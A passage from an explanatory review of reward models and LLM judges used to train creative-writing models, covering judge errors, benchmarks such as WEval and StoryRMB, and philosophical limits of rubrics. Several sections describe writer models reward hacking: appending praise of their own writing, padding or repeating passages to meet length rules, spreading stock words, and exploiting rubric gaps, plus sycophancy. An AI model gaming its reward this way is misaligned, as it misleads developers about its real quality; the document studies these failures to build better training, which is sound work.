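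| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science ones. During training, the reward it gave rose sharply, while the panel's scores rose much less and then levelled off. Some increase in the rejected share is expected because the real improvements run out first. But between steps 200 and 450, the medical model also lost a quarter of its earlier gain on HealthBench, while the model trained with the stronger judge kept improving.

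The judges made three kinds of mistake, in roughly equal numbers. They accepted responses that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for things a response didn't say, or accepted a response on the right topic when the criterion required a particular claim. All three could happen with stories. If a criterion says that the ghost must be frightening at first but harmless by the end, a weak judge might accept a ghost that is harmless throughout.

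In fiction, a judge is sometimes right to credit what a text leaves unstated. A medical answer has to state the dose, but the top level for "memory loss in particulars" in the grandmother rubric requires something the reader has to infer. A judge strict enough for medical answers could mark down a good poem for being subtle.

A better judge also can't make up for an incomplete rubric. Even when the stronger judge was used for training, evaluation judges who followed the rubrics preferred the trained model's answers, while those without a rubric preferred the answers from before training. The trained model covered more points but did worse on factual correctness, conciseness and relevance. In the grandmother example, the equivalent might be a list of everything she has mislaid, with twelve line breaks.

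### Length, self-praise and impressive words

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, identifies style, and above all length, as the most common target of reward hacking. It attributes this to scalar reward models, which compress everything that people value into one number. A simple pattern, such as longer answers being better on average, survives this compression more easily than a subtle quality like conciseness.

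Jia and colleagues found a stranger form of padding in the largely unreadable responses of the model they trained with a scalar reward model. The model added explanations and praise of its own writing after the text, apparently because the reward model scored a text higher when a note after it explained how good it was. These additions made up 22% of the length of its average response, compared with less than 5% for the model trained with comparisons, whose responses were also 31% shorter overall.

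Length rules such as those in UniCreative and *POLARIS* limit the number of words but can't ensure that the words are worth reading. *LongWriter-Zero* (2025), a model for very long texts, was trained with penalties for overlapping sentences and repeated word sequences, but it still sometimes met its length requirement by repeating passages with slight changes. Its reward model also had a mild bias towards sophisticated-sounding terms. This bias is harder to correct with a rule, because whether a word is pretentious depends on the sentence it appears in.

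### Nonsense that judges rate highly

Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, tested how strongly judges favour such language. According to The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026), he began with three plain sentences about a man who walks down a rainy street and sees a surveillance camera. He then wrote increasingly far-fetched versions by adding references to the body, film-noir atmosphere and technical jargon. OpenAI's models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 rated each version out of 10 for literary quality, and Heilig repeated the tests many times.

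The models consistently rated the nonsense higher, even with their reasoning switched on. One of the versions they rated highly begins "Goetterdaemmerung's corpus haemorrhaged through cryptographic hash, eschaton pooling in existential void". Adding nonsense to an argument also changed how the models evaluated it, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse.

Heilig published a similar experiment in August 2025, shortly after GPT-5 came out. He later noticed that GPT labelled some of his test phrases a "literary experiment", and he suspects someone at OpenAI had modified the chatbot to recognise them. If he is right, a retest with the old phrases would measure only whether the model recognises them. The effect persisted up to GPT-5.4, which suggests that any such fix was narrow.

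Henry Shevlin, a researcher at the University of Cambridge who was not involved, replied that people may not be so different. The objection is reasonable, because Heilig's starting text is deliberately flat, and plenty of human readers might give a higher mark for literary quality to anything with an image in it. A better test would compare the nonsense with good prose and have human readers rate the same passages. But even if people share the weakness, it matters more in training, which applies the judge to thousands of texts and reinforces whichever ones exploit the weakness best.

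Heilig warns that developers who use models to judge each other's work can pass such effects from one model to the next, and he reports seeing this in his tests. This could plausibly explain overwrought AI prose, and it fits the purple prose that Rajendhran and colleagues saw when they trained towards their rubric's strengths. But Heilig's ratings alone can't establish that this explains GPT-5's own stories, because they show what the model rates highly, not which rewards shaped it.

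Training a writer model on general readers' choices may push it towards easy sentiment, rather than the obscurity that training on a model's ratings may produce. *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (2026) reports a study in which readers found texts by language models kitschy. It also describes an earlier study in which people preferred AI poems to human ones because the AI poems were more straightforward and accessible.

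### Do judges prefer machine prose?

A judge may also favour text that it or a similar model wrote, a bias called self-preference. GPT-5.4 may have shown this bias in the test of *POLARIS*, where it scored its own stories higher on average than published ones, but its stories may instead have fitted the rubric better.

*The human-authorship halo* (2025) describes a bias among both human and AI judges of literary style towards writing attributed to humans. A judge that prefers machine prose when it doesn't know the author could therefore switch to human prose when told who wrote each text. In training, the judge usually isn't told, so any preference comes from the writing itself.

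In an ordinary GRPO group, a fixed bonus for machine prose would have no effect, because every text would get it. It would matter in *POLARIS*, where a published story competes with five from the writer model, because a biased judge would reduce the human story's influence. The bonus could also matter in an ordinary group if it were larger for prose more typical of a model. The most typical story would then win, and its style would become more pronounced with each round. A judge from the writer model's own family would be poorly suited to detecting this, which is a good reason to evaluate with judges from several companies, as Mahmoud and colleagues did.

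### The same story for everyone

A score for single texts can't register that the writer model has told the same story many times before. If π(*y* | *q*) is the probability that the writer model answers query *q* with text *y*, its average reward is

$$J = \sum_y \pi(y \mid q)\, r(q, y)$$

An average can't exceed the largest value in it, so *J* is highest when the writer model always produces the text with the top score. Suppose there are only three possible poems, with scores of 8.0, 7.9 and 7.0. A perfectly optimised model would produce the first poem every time, although no reader would care about a difference of 0.1.

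This matters to someone who asks for more than one poem and to everyone who reads a lot of machine writing, but it doesn't harm someone who asks for one poem and reads only that. In a second experiment by Baldo and colleagues, on counselling conversations, the share of replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%, though "Okay" is a perfectly good way to start any one reply.

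One remedy is to add a diversity term to the reward. A common choice is entropy, which is higher when the writer model spreads its probability over more texts:

$$J_\tau = J + \tau H(\pi), \qquad H(\pi) = -\sum_y \pi(y \mid q) \log \pi(y \mid q)$$

The best distribution then gives each text a probability proportional to exp(*r*/τ). With τ = 0.5, the writer model would produce the three poems 51%, 42% and 7% of the time. Whoever trains the model has to choose τ, and a higher value gives more variety but a lower average score.

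Entropy counts different wordings as different texts, however, so eight poems could all describe the house keys in the fridge and still score well on it. A developer could instead lower each poem's reward according to its similarity to the others in its group, which would favour the one poem about something else. But if all eight contain the keys, they all lose about the same amount and the penalty cancels out of their advantages. The comparison also has to include poems from other queries, because a word like "galactic" spreads from one query to the next. Some similarity within a group is appropriate, since all eight poems are supposed to be about the same grandmother.

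### Less flattery, more creativity?

In *Unlearning Sycophancy Improves Machine Creativity in Large Language Models* (November 2026), Ling, Kong and colleagues tried to make writing more varied indirectly, by reducing sycophancy, a model's tendency to echo the user's opinions. They took 400 prompts in which users describe themselves and their views, added an instruction to be sycophantic, and collected the model's answers. Then they trained the model to be less likely to give those answers when the instruction was absent. They gave the first 15 tokens little weight in this training, because otherwise the model mostly unlearned openings such as "You are absolutely right!" and kept the flattery that followed.

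To measure creativity, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reward model on LitBench's training pairs to predict which of two stories would get more upvotes on Reddit. It preferred the new stories to the original model's in 88.2% of comparisons for Llama-3-8B and 70.5% for Qwen2.5-7B. They used two other measures as well. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored stories on the EQ-Bench Creative Writing rubric, and a word test asked the models for ten unrelated nouns and measured how far apart their meanings were. The results for Llama show how little these measures have in common:

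| Version of Llama-3-8B | Wins against the original | Rubric score | Word test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 40.2 | 81.6 |
| Earlier unlearning method (NPO) | 68.8% | 42.6 | 81.8 |
| Ling and colleagues' method | 88.2% | 42.0 | 82.5 |
| Control run ("Naive") | 4.5% | 20.3 | 87.2 |

The earlier method has the higher rubric score but wins far less often. A win rate measures how often one story beats another, not by how much, so a small but consistent improvement could explain both the 88.2% win rate and the rubric gain of less than two points. Qwen's rubric score rose from 31.1 to 34.2.

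Nobody trained the writer models to raise the upvote predictor's score, so over-optimisation against it can't explain the win rates. But Ling and colleagues justify the predictor by its accuracy on stories that people wrote for Reddit, then apply it to stories by language models. On model-written stories, the best scalar model in LitBench matched crowd-workers' choices only 57% of the time. No human readers compared the stories in Ling and colleagues' study. The results show that a small model scores the new stories as more like popular Reddit stories, which is a much narrower finding than an improvement in creativity.

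The paper also reports a correlation of −0.96 between sycophancy and creativity across 30 Llama checkpoints. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because creativity again means the win rate, and both quantities change during training. Ling and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't established a causal link.

The evidence that the stories became more varied is stronger. Self-BLEU, which uses BLEU to measure how much wording a model's outputs share, fell from 0.33 to 0.22 for Llama, though only from 0.22 to 0.21 for Qwen. The model from the control run did best at naming unrelated words, but its stories lost to the original model's more than 95% of the time, which is a reason not to use such measures as rewards by themselves.

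### Remedies and what they leave open

Fixing the criteria before the judge reads the text, as IP-GRM and Writer-R1 do, prevents the writer model from influencing them, but the model can still meet them without writing well. The rubrics in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments also existed before any response, and the models still exploited them.

Two newer methods change the rubric itself. *RubricArmor* finds and repairs defects in a rubric before training starts. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out some of the criteria at random at each training step, so that the writer model can't specialise in one fixed list. Dropout should reduce the reward from any single loophole, but if no criterion in the full list covers a quality, such as how the lines sound, dropout won't add it.

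Comparing a text with others from the same group cancels out a judge's general harshness. It may also reduce padding, since Jia and colleagues' comparison-trained model produced much less of it, although that model was also trained with a different kind of reward model. As in the moth example, comparisons within the group can't detect a fault that every poem shares. Adding some poems from early in training to the comparisons would make the moths noticeable to a human reader, but the faulty reward model would still score the poems with moths higher.

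The best-tested remedy for stock phrases is the system of evolving penalties that Baldo and colleagues developed. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent texts, two for each of 16 queries, along with their scores. It looks for dubious habits in the texts that training is currently reinforcing, and proposes a penalty only if a habit appears for at least two queries. A smaller model then checks every new text against the list, and each penalty that applies lowers the reward by 0.5. The system drops a penalty when no sampled text triggers it any more. For stories, the results were:

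| Reward | Reward model's score, late in training | EQ-Bench, best | EQ-Bench, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 12.19 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With evolving penalties | 10.93 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 1.26 between two stories' scores means that about 78% of readers should prefer the higher-scoring story. So by this formula, the reward model predicted that readers would clearly prefer the stories from the writer model with the galaxies, but the other writer model scored almost five points higher on the benchmark over the same late part of training.

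Because the system reads texts for several queries together, it can detect habits that a score for single texts misses. But it has to catch them early, because once all sixteen stories in a group contain "galactic", each loses 0.5 and their advantages stay the same. In the counselling experiment, the most common habits persisted at low rates until the end. A language model also decides which habits are bad, so it might never list the kind of dense imagery that impressed Heilig's judges. The writer model could also evade a penalty by rephrasing, as LongWriter-Zero did with its repetitions.

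Baldo and colleagues found that retraining the reward model on the discovered habits did not prevent reward hacking, and that the penalties still improved the results afterwards. Retraining seems more thorough than adding penalties, since it would remove the faults from the score itself. But the result makes sense if a reward model has many faults, because correcting the ones already found leaves others that the writing model then learns to exploit.

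Another option is to stop early. If Baldo and colleagues had stopped at the peak, training on the reward model alone would have ended at 58.9 instead of 54.8, which is still below what they achieved with the penalties. The peak is hard to recognize during training because the reward keeps rising. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no other judge. The model writes responses with the rubric in its input, and they compare the probabilities it assigns to those responses with and without the rubric. The two probabilities move closer together while the model is learning to follow the rubric without being shown it. In all four runs, this signal peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score. It doesn't measure whether the rubric has the right criteria.

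The remaining option is to collect fresh human judgements. *Rubric Dropout* uses a stronger judge from another model family to check responses every 20 steps. This is practical throughout training, but the paper acknowledges that a stronger judge is not ground truth. *LongWriter-Zero* recommends regular checks by people. These work best if readers compare texts from different stages of training without seeing the training rubric or knowing which stage each text came from. Human checks are expensive, however. If 57% of readers' choices favour the earlier stories, a developer needs about 400 independent comparisons for an 80% chance of detecting the preference, which is affordable at a few checkpoints but not at every step. Comparing pairs of stories for the same query would also hide the sameness, since each reader might see "galactic" only once or twice. Someone has to read twenty stories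 for twenty different queries in one sitting to notice it.

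## Which qualities of a text the score can capture

The remedies for over-optimisation make a score harder to exploit, but they can't make it measure a quality that it misses. Whether a score built from written criteria measures good writing depends on three claims:

1. Someone can state in advance what makes a text good for a query.
2. A judge can tell from the text whether it meets each criterion.
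3. The more fully a text meets the criteria, the better it is.

Scalar reward models have no written criteria, so they depend only on a looser form of the second claim, that the model can recognise quality from the text.

### Stating the criteria in advance

The query often determines much of what a good response needs. For example, a toast for a retiring bus driver should be short, mention her by name and leave out any disciplinary problems. In WritingBench, people's choices matched criteria written for each query much better than they matched fixed lists of criteria.

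Some philosophers defend principles of this kind for art in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of the Aesthetic* (2009) describes two versions. Stephen Davies ties each principle to a type of work, so a feature might improve a Hollywood Western but not a symphony. John Bender treats principles as tendencies, so a certain feature usually, but not always, makes a work better. A criterion written for one query is like one of Davies's principles for a very narrow type of work.

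The philosopher Frank Sibley's *Aesthetic Concepts* (1959) argues that no list of ordinary features can guarantee that a work has an aesthetic quality such as grace. Ordinary features are those that anyone with normal senses and intelligence can confirm, such as a novel's many characters or a poem's rhymes. Seeing that a poem is moving or tightly knit also takes taste, by which Sibley means an ability to notice things, not a personal preference. These qualities still depend on ordinary features, since a drawing is graceful because of its particular lines.

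Sibley contrasts aesthetic qualities such as delicacy with intelligence. There is no strict definition of an intelligent person, but being good at chess can only count in someone's favour, and with enough evidence of this kind nobody can deny that the person is intelligent. A poem's features don't always count in the same direction, since regular metre and rhyme give one poem its strength and make another monotonous. Listing exceptions doesn't produce a reliable rule either, because a vase could have every feature typical of delicate vases, and none that usually spoils them, and still be insipid.

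If Sibley is right, no revision would fully fix the rubric for the grandmother poem. A bad poem can meet every criterion that a judge can check without taste, and a judge needs taste to apply a criterion such as "emotional depth".

Eddy Zemach argues that a snob without taste could learn to tell delicate objects from coarse ones by other cues, just as a colour-blind physicist can identify red objects by measuring wavelengths. In *Why Aesthetic Value Judgements Cannot Be Justified*, Tomáš Kulka replies that beauty has no equivalent of a wavelength. Someone could ruin the *Mona Lisa* by twisting her mouth while leaving more than 99% of a point-by-point description of the painting unchanged.

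But Kulka thinks Sibley's claim is too broad, because rules can identify styles and some faults. If a play repeats its first three minutes for two hours, we can conclude that it is boring without seeing it. Kulka argues that rules can't guarantee merits, because otherwise someone could write a manual for producing masterpieces.

A reward model doesn't need a guarantee, however, because it only has to be right more often than wrong. Sibley accepts that a person without taste could work out rules and "frequently say the right things", but he adds that a slight change in the object could ruin such a person's calculations at any time. That warning matters most during training, which favours the texts that the rules overrate.

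Kulka's distinction also suggests that criteria for faults are more reliable than criteria for merits. The *POLARIS* rubric already gives more points to faults. But a story can be free of faults and still be dull, so a score that emphasizes faults works better for rejecting bad stories than for finding excellent ones.

### Recognising quality in the text

A criterion can help a judge even if it isn't a rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Arnold Isenberg's view that critics who point out a wavelike contour in a painting are giving "directions for perceiving", so that other people can see what they saw. They aren't claiming that such contours make paintings good. A rubric could likewise direct the judge's attention, for example to what a character does with her hands. The judge would still have to recognise whether the passage works. Sibley says people learn words like "graceful"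 from examples, and language models have plenty of examples to learn from.

Some of what a judge needs isn't in the text. In *Aesthetic Properties*, Kendall Walton returns to his 1970 argument that a work's aesthetic properties depend partly on its historical context. His best-known example is Picasso's *Guernica*, which looks violent and dynamic as a painting. Walton imagines an art form called "guernicas", in which the same colours and shapes stand out from the wall like a relief map. Picasso's flat original would look cold or dull if it were seen as one of these.

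A paragraph full of clichés could be a bad romance or a good parody of one. If the query is for a parody, the judge can use it to interpret the paragraph. But if the query is only for a love scene and the writer model produces a parody, the judge has to infer this from the text.

### Adding the criteria up

Combining many imperfect criteria can make a score more reliable, because a mistake on any one matters less. Sibley later argued that some qualities, such as grace, balance and comedy, are general reasons to think well of a work. It makes sense to call a play good because it is comical, but not because it lasts an hour. But he accepted that comical elements can make a particular work worse.

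A simple sum can't represent this. Suppose a score has the form

$$R = a\,m + b\,s$$

where *m* is 1 if a poem's metre is regular and 0 if it isn't, and *s* is 1 if the poem is a lullaby and 0 if the speaker is panicking. Making the metre regular changes the score by *a* in both kinds of poem. The score therefore can't favour regular metre in the lullaby and irregular metre in the panicked speech, even if every reader does.

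Criteria written for the query solve this problem if the query asks for a lullaby, but not if it asks for a poem about someone's sister and leaves the form to the writer model. A judge that gives an overall verdict and a scalar reward model can both take the combination into account.

### Five hard cases

A story can be better for breaking its instructions. For example, a query might ask for ten diary entries by a lighthouse keeper and get a story with seven, the last of which stops in the middle of a sentence about footsteps on the stairs. The criterion "ten entries" comes straight from the query and the judge applies it correctly, but the missing entries are the best thing about the story. A penalty still makes sense, because most diaries with three entries missing are simply unfinished. A small deduction would let the rest of the story make up for the missing entries, but *RLMR* gives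 a text that breaks a constraint a negative advantage however good it is.

The score for deliberately flat prose can depend on the criterion. A passage in which a widower washes one plate, dries it and puts it back with the others would score low for vivid language but might get full marks for showing grief through action. The judge also has to tell restraint from a lack of skill, and the same passage could show either. The judges in Heilig's tests preferred ornate nonsense to plain sentences, so flat prose is probably at a disadvantage.

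For a parody of bad writing, such as the opening of the worst novel ever written, the criteria can require clichés and mixed metaphors. But twenty clichés aren't necessarily funnier than four, so counting them would reward adding more even when they don't make the parody funnier. Parody also counts against Kulka's view that rules can identify faults, because a cliché that spoils a serious novel can be essential to a parody.

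A judge that reads the whole story can take into account an ending that changes the meaning of the opening. Suppose a woman lays two places for dinner and complains that her husband is late again, and the last page reveals that he drowned eleven years ago. Until then, the opening looks like routine domestic comedy, so a judge that scores a long story chapter by chapter would mark it down too early. GRPO gives every token in a story the same advantage. This is crude for most stories, but it works well here because the opening shares the credit for the ending it prepares.

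Suppose a competent poem gets 7 on each of five criteria. Another gets 6 on four of them and 10 for imagery, because of one line that readers will remember for years. The competent poem wins with an average of 7.0 to 6.8. Doubling the weight of imagery would raise the second poem to 7.3 and make it the winner, but it would also help every poem with showy images and little else.

### Explicit requirements

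Scores work best for requirements that the query states. *From Coarse to Fine* (Ren, Pan et al., 2026) introduces WEval, a test of whether reward models detect when a response ignores some of these requirements. It uses 550 writing queries, each with five requirements about content, style, format or length. DeepSeek-R1 wrote five responses to each query. The researchers gave it all five requirements for one response and randomly removed one, two, three or four for the others.

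A reward model ranks the five responses against the full query. The correct order runs from the response with no requirements removed to the one with four removed. A correlation of 1 means the ranking matches this order exactly, and −1 means it is reversed.

| Scorer | Correlation | Rankings entirely correct |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 0.957 | 79.4% |
| Ren and colleagues' 7B reward model | 0.946 | 78.0% |
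| Qwen2.5-72B as judge | 0.936 | 78.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B as judge | 0.854 | 60.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Qwen3-8B) | 0.825 | 45.3% |
| Writing-Critic-7B | 0.806 | 42.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama-3.1-8B) | 0.754 | 32.9% |

The best models did almost as well as the human annotators, who got a fifth of the rankings wrong, perhaps because a response can meet a requirement by chance. For example, DeepSeek-R1 might write fewer than 500 words without an instruction to do so.

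Writing-Critic-7B, apparently the critic from WritingBench, did worse than an ordinary model of the same size. Its correlation of 0.806 means that it ordered about 90% of pairs correctly, but many pairs are easy because the responses differ by two or more missing requirements. If all its mistakes were between neighbours in the ranking, it would get about a quarter of the neighbouring pairs wrong. Such mistakes matter in training, where eight responses to the same query may differ by only one requirement.

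Ren and colleagues use the same idea to train reward models, in a method called WRL. They treat a response to the full query as preferred and a response to the query with requirements removed as rejected, then train on these pairs with the Bradley-Terry formula, so they need no human preference labels. Their model has an advantage on WEval because they made its responses in the same way, but it still came first when GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the test responses.

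Training Qwen2.5-7B with this reward model and GRPO raised its WritingBench score from 57.0 to 64.4 out of 100, and its score in literature and art from 53.0 to 59.0. The overall score was 62.1 after training with an ordinary Qwen2.5-7B judge and 61.2 after training with a Skywork reward model. The three reward models rank in the same order on WEval, which is encouraging but only weak evidence that WEval predicts training results.

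WEval can't show which of two stories is better written if both follow their instructions. WRL also trains a model to score a text lower for ignoring a requirement, so the diary with seven entries, however good its ending, would probably lose to one with ten.

### Fluency, coherence and characterisation

*StoryAlign* tests other qualities with a benchmark called StoryRMB. It contains 1,133 sets of four stories that share a premise, and the reward model has to pick the preferred story, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The results are split into five groups according to the quality that most distinguished the preferred story:

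| Model | Fluency | Coherence | Characterisation | Creativity | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 36.0% | 29.4% | 26.5% | 32.3% | 30.9% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 56.4% | 52.4% | 44.2% | 48.8% | 43.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.4% | 55.8% | 47.0% | 53.1% | 48.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.4% | 57.7% | 57.2% | 51.7% | 52.2% |
| GPT-4o | 73.3% | 63.4% | 66.0% | 63.7% | 67.6% |
| StoryReward (Qwen3-8B) | 74.2% | 77.5% | 71.6% | 78.8% | 69.1% |

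Eight of the thirteen existing models did best on fluency. This fits the poor results on WritingPreferenceBench, which leaves out texts with serious errors. Each group contains only 136 to 292 sets, so most figures have a margin of error of 5 to 8 points, and the differences between the other qualities are less certain.

The column headings also overstate what the test measures. Language models scored the stories on each quality, and the researchers used those scores to sort the sets into groups. GPT-4o's 66.0% is therefore how often it picked the preferred story when other language models had rated that story as standing out for characterisation, not how often it judged characters correctly.

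The researchers trained their own model, StoryReward, on about 100,000 pairs of stories. This training raised the average accuracy of Qwen3-8B from 53.5% to 75.0%, so reward models can learn much more about stories than general training teaches them. However, improving accuracy on one quality may reduce it on another. When the researchers replaced the pairs based on the popularity of human stories with other data, accuracy rose by 7 points on characterisation and 5 on coherence but fell by 8 on creativity.

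StoryReward also has better evidence from human readers. People ranked 16 AI stories for each of about 100 premises, and StoryReward's choice ranked below another reward model's choice in fewer than 30% of comparisons. By contrast, a scorer that Chakrabarty and colleagues trained on professional edits got 24.0% on StoryRMB, no better than guessing. It learned from single paragraphs, while StoryRMB's stories average about 3,000 words, so a model that judges prose well may not judge a whole story well.

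### Why one evaluator scored 94% and 54%

*StoryAlign* tested a rating method from *Do Language Models Enjoy Their Own Stories?* (Chhun, Suchanek and Clavel, 2024) on StoryRMB before using it to check StoryReward's choices. The method picked the preferred story in 94% of the sets with only AI stories, but in just 54% of the sets with one human story and three AI stories. Chhun and colleagues had found that language models beat earlier automatic measures at comparing story-writing systems, which is easier than picking the best of four stories.

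Each set contains four stories, so 54% is more than twice what guessing would achieve. It would be close to chance if the sets were "pairs", as the appendix calls them. The gap between the two figures is still large, and the way the researchers made the labels may explain part of it.

For 394 of the 624 AI-only sets, the label began as a ranking by four language models. Human annotators then checked it, and the researchers kept the models' ranking if an annotator couldn't decide. The 94% may therefore partly measure how well one language model agrees with others. In the mixed sets, the researchers presumed the human story was best and asked annotators only to confirm this. They dropped 91 of the 600 sets because annotators were unsure.

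*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) gives a reason to question that presumption. The researchers collected ratings of 100 stories by five language models and 100 human stories from WritingPrompts, which also supplied the human stories in StoryRMB. Readers found little difference between the two groups. On a five-point scale, they gave the human stories 3.16 for creativity and the AI stories 3.27. The only significant differences, in elaboration and authenticity, favoured the AI stories. Some of the evaluator's supposed mistakes on the mixed sets may therefore be choices that many readers would share.

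Tutone and colleagues found that their language-model judge had a clear bias towards AI prose. Although it wasn't told who had written the stories, it gave every AI story the maximum score for six qualities, including creativity and originality, and scored AI stories significantly higher than human ones on all eleven qualities measured. It rated AI stories higher than readers did, whether or not the human stories were better.

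The 94% agreement with other models about which AI story is best doesn't show that an evaluator can recognise good writing outside the range of what models usually produce. Because an ordinary GRPO group contains only AI stories, a developer might still take the figure as evidence that the evaluator is reliable on the stories it will score in training. If the evaluator prefers typical AI prose, training can make stories better by its standard without bringing them any closer to the human writing that people admire.

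### Originality depends on other texts

A text's originality depends on what else has been written. The first ghost story whose narrator turned out to be dead was original, but the same story written today would not be. A reward *R*(*q*, *y*) depends only on the query and the text, so it can't change when other people start using the twist. A judge's training data gives it some information about which ideas are common, but not about what the writer model has recently written for other users.

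A measure of originality therefore needs a collection of other texts, *C*. One simple form would be

$$O(y \mid C) = 1 - \max_{z \in C} \text{sim}(y, z)$$

where sim is the similarity between two texts, from 0 to 1. If the most similar story in the collection has a similarity of 0.3, the new story gets 0.7. Once the collection contains a near-copy with a similarity of 0.9, the same story gets 0.1. The measure is still reference-free in the sense used here, because nobody treats the stories in the collection as examples to imitate. The difficult part is measuring similarity between ideas and not just between words.

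Existing measures mostly compare words. The Creativity Index, as *CreativityPrism* (2025) explains it, looks for word sequences from a text in a large collection of public writing. Let *U*_L be the share of the text's words that aren't part of any *L*-word sequence found in the collection. The index averages this share over lengths from 5 to 12:

$$\text{CI} = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{L=5}^{12} U_L$$

Suppose a 14-word sentence begins "It was a dark and stormy night" and otherwise matches nothing in the collection. Half of its words belong to a known sequence of 5, 6 or 7 words, so *U*_L is 0.5 at those lengths and 1 at the five longer ones. The index is (3 × 0.5 + 5 × 1)/8 = 0.81, which is high for a sentence with such a famous opening. Scrambling the words would bring the index close to 1.

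*Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025) raises the same objection based on tests of research ideas and problem-solving, where texts with original ideas didn't necessarily contain many unique word sequences. For stories, Tutone and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the index and readers' ratings of creativity.

In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) had 26 professional writers read passages from *The New Yorker* and by language models, and rate whether individual phrases made sense, suited the context and seemed novel. A phrase counted as creative if it passed all three tests. About 91% of the phrases with the rarest wording were not creative by this standard. GPT-5's "whisper that embarrassed the chairs", for example, is rare but didn't suit its context. A quarter of the creative phrases, including "Even when you're here, you're not here", had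 more common wording than average.

Rare wording is a weak sign of creativity, too weak to use as a reward by itself. The writers rated 9% of the rare phrases as creative, slightly more than the roughly 7% of all phrases they rated as novel. In passages by the two open models in the study, rarer phrases were also less likely to suit their context, which was not true of the human passages. Training a model to use rarer wording could therefore produce more ill-fitting phrases.

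Another common measure is perplexity, which is higher when a language model finds the words of a text harder to predict. For a text of *N* words it is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

where *p* is the probability that the model gives to each word after the words before it. *CLIN* (2026), a method for short Persian literary texts, uses perplexity to measure how unusual a text is in the language as a whole, then multiplies the result by a measure of how unusual it is for its topic. If a love poem scores 0.8 on the first and 0.1 on the second, its originality is 0.08. This prevents a poem from scoring well just because love poems use unusual words, but a familiar idea in fresh words could still get a high score.

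Readers don't seem to value unpredictable wording for its own sake. In Tutone and colleagues' study, stories with higher perplexity got slightly lower ratings on almost every quality. The judge itself even tended to give lower originality ratings to stories it predicted less well.

Judges have had mixed results in rating originality. Saakyan and colleagues found that language models' novelty ratings matched experts' preferences on a separate dataset better than a measure based on word sequences did. But Tutone and colleagues' judge gave every AI story full marks for originality, which would make its score useless for comparing stories in a GRPO group. Judges may do better when they look for unusual phrases than when they rate a whole story, although the two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

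The judge's creativity scores also seem to measure something different from readers' creativity ratings. The judge's scores were most closely related to its scores for elaboration and unrelated to surprise, while readers' ratings were closely related to novelty, originality and surprise. A writer model trained on this judge's creativity score could learn to add detail instead of writing anything unexpected.

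### Emotional effect and voice

Neither StoryRMB nor Tutone and colleagues' survey measures emotional effect separately. The closest quality in the survey is surprise, which also depends on the reader's reaction. On the human stories, the judge's surprise scores correlated at 0.01 with the readers'. The judge gave most stories close to the maximum for surprise, which makes a strong correlation harder to find, but its elaboration scores were just as high and correlated at 0.31 with the readers' ratings.

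Elaboration is easier for a judge to assess than emotional effect because the details are on the page. A judge can also check whether a story mentions grief or a character cries. Predicting whether a reader will be moved is harder because it depends partly on the reader. A slightly clumsy poem about someone's own grandmother may affect that person more than a better poem would affect a stranger. Criteria that reward emotion may also lead a writer model to name feelings, because a judge can easily find a sentence like "she was heartbroken".

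Voice has a similar problem, because a reward model can learn its surface features. An early version of StoryReward used human-written continuations as the preferred stories and AI continuations as the rejected ones. Its accuracy on StoryRMB was below 30%, close to guessing, and the researchers suspect it had learned superficial differences between human and AI prose. The final version chose stories with more very short and very long sentences than the benchmark's preferred stories had. Human writing often has this uneven rhythm, but a model could produce it by cutting sentences at random.

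Voice also depends on other texts, since a wry, melancholy narrator may seem distinctive in one story but tiresome after many stories with similar narrators. Annotators praised the voices in POLARIS-9B's stories, which suggests that training on a score can still help with voice.

### How far to trust a score for each quality

These ratings are rough, because the evidence comes from different models, texts and readers:

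| Quality | Main evidence | How far to trust a score |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit requirements | The best models nearly match people on WEval | High, especially if a program checks the counts. A story that breaks a rule for good reason will still lose. |
| Grammar and fluency | Most existing models do best on StoryRMB's fluency group | Fairly high for finding errors. Of little use once all the texts are fluent, and risky for deliberately flat prose. |
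| Coherence | GPT-4o 63% and StoryReward 78% on the relevant StoryRMB group | Moderate. Better for obvious breaks than for a phrase that doesn't suit its context. |
| Characterisation | GPT-4o 66% and StoryReward 72%, in a group defined by language models' scores | Moderate at best, until people label this quality directly. |
| Original wording | Rare phrases are only slightly more likely to be creative | Low. Useful for finding copied phrases, but not as a reward by itself. |
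| Original ideas | Tutone and colleagues' judge gave every AI story full marks for originality | Very low for a single text. The scorer needs other stories to compare it with. |
| Emotional effect | No direct test, and no correlation between judge and readers on surprise | Low. Readers have to check it. |
| Voice | StoryReward favours uneven sentence lengths, but annotators praised POLARIS-9B's voices | Low. A score may reward the surface features of human prose. |
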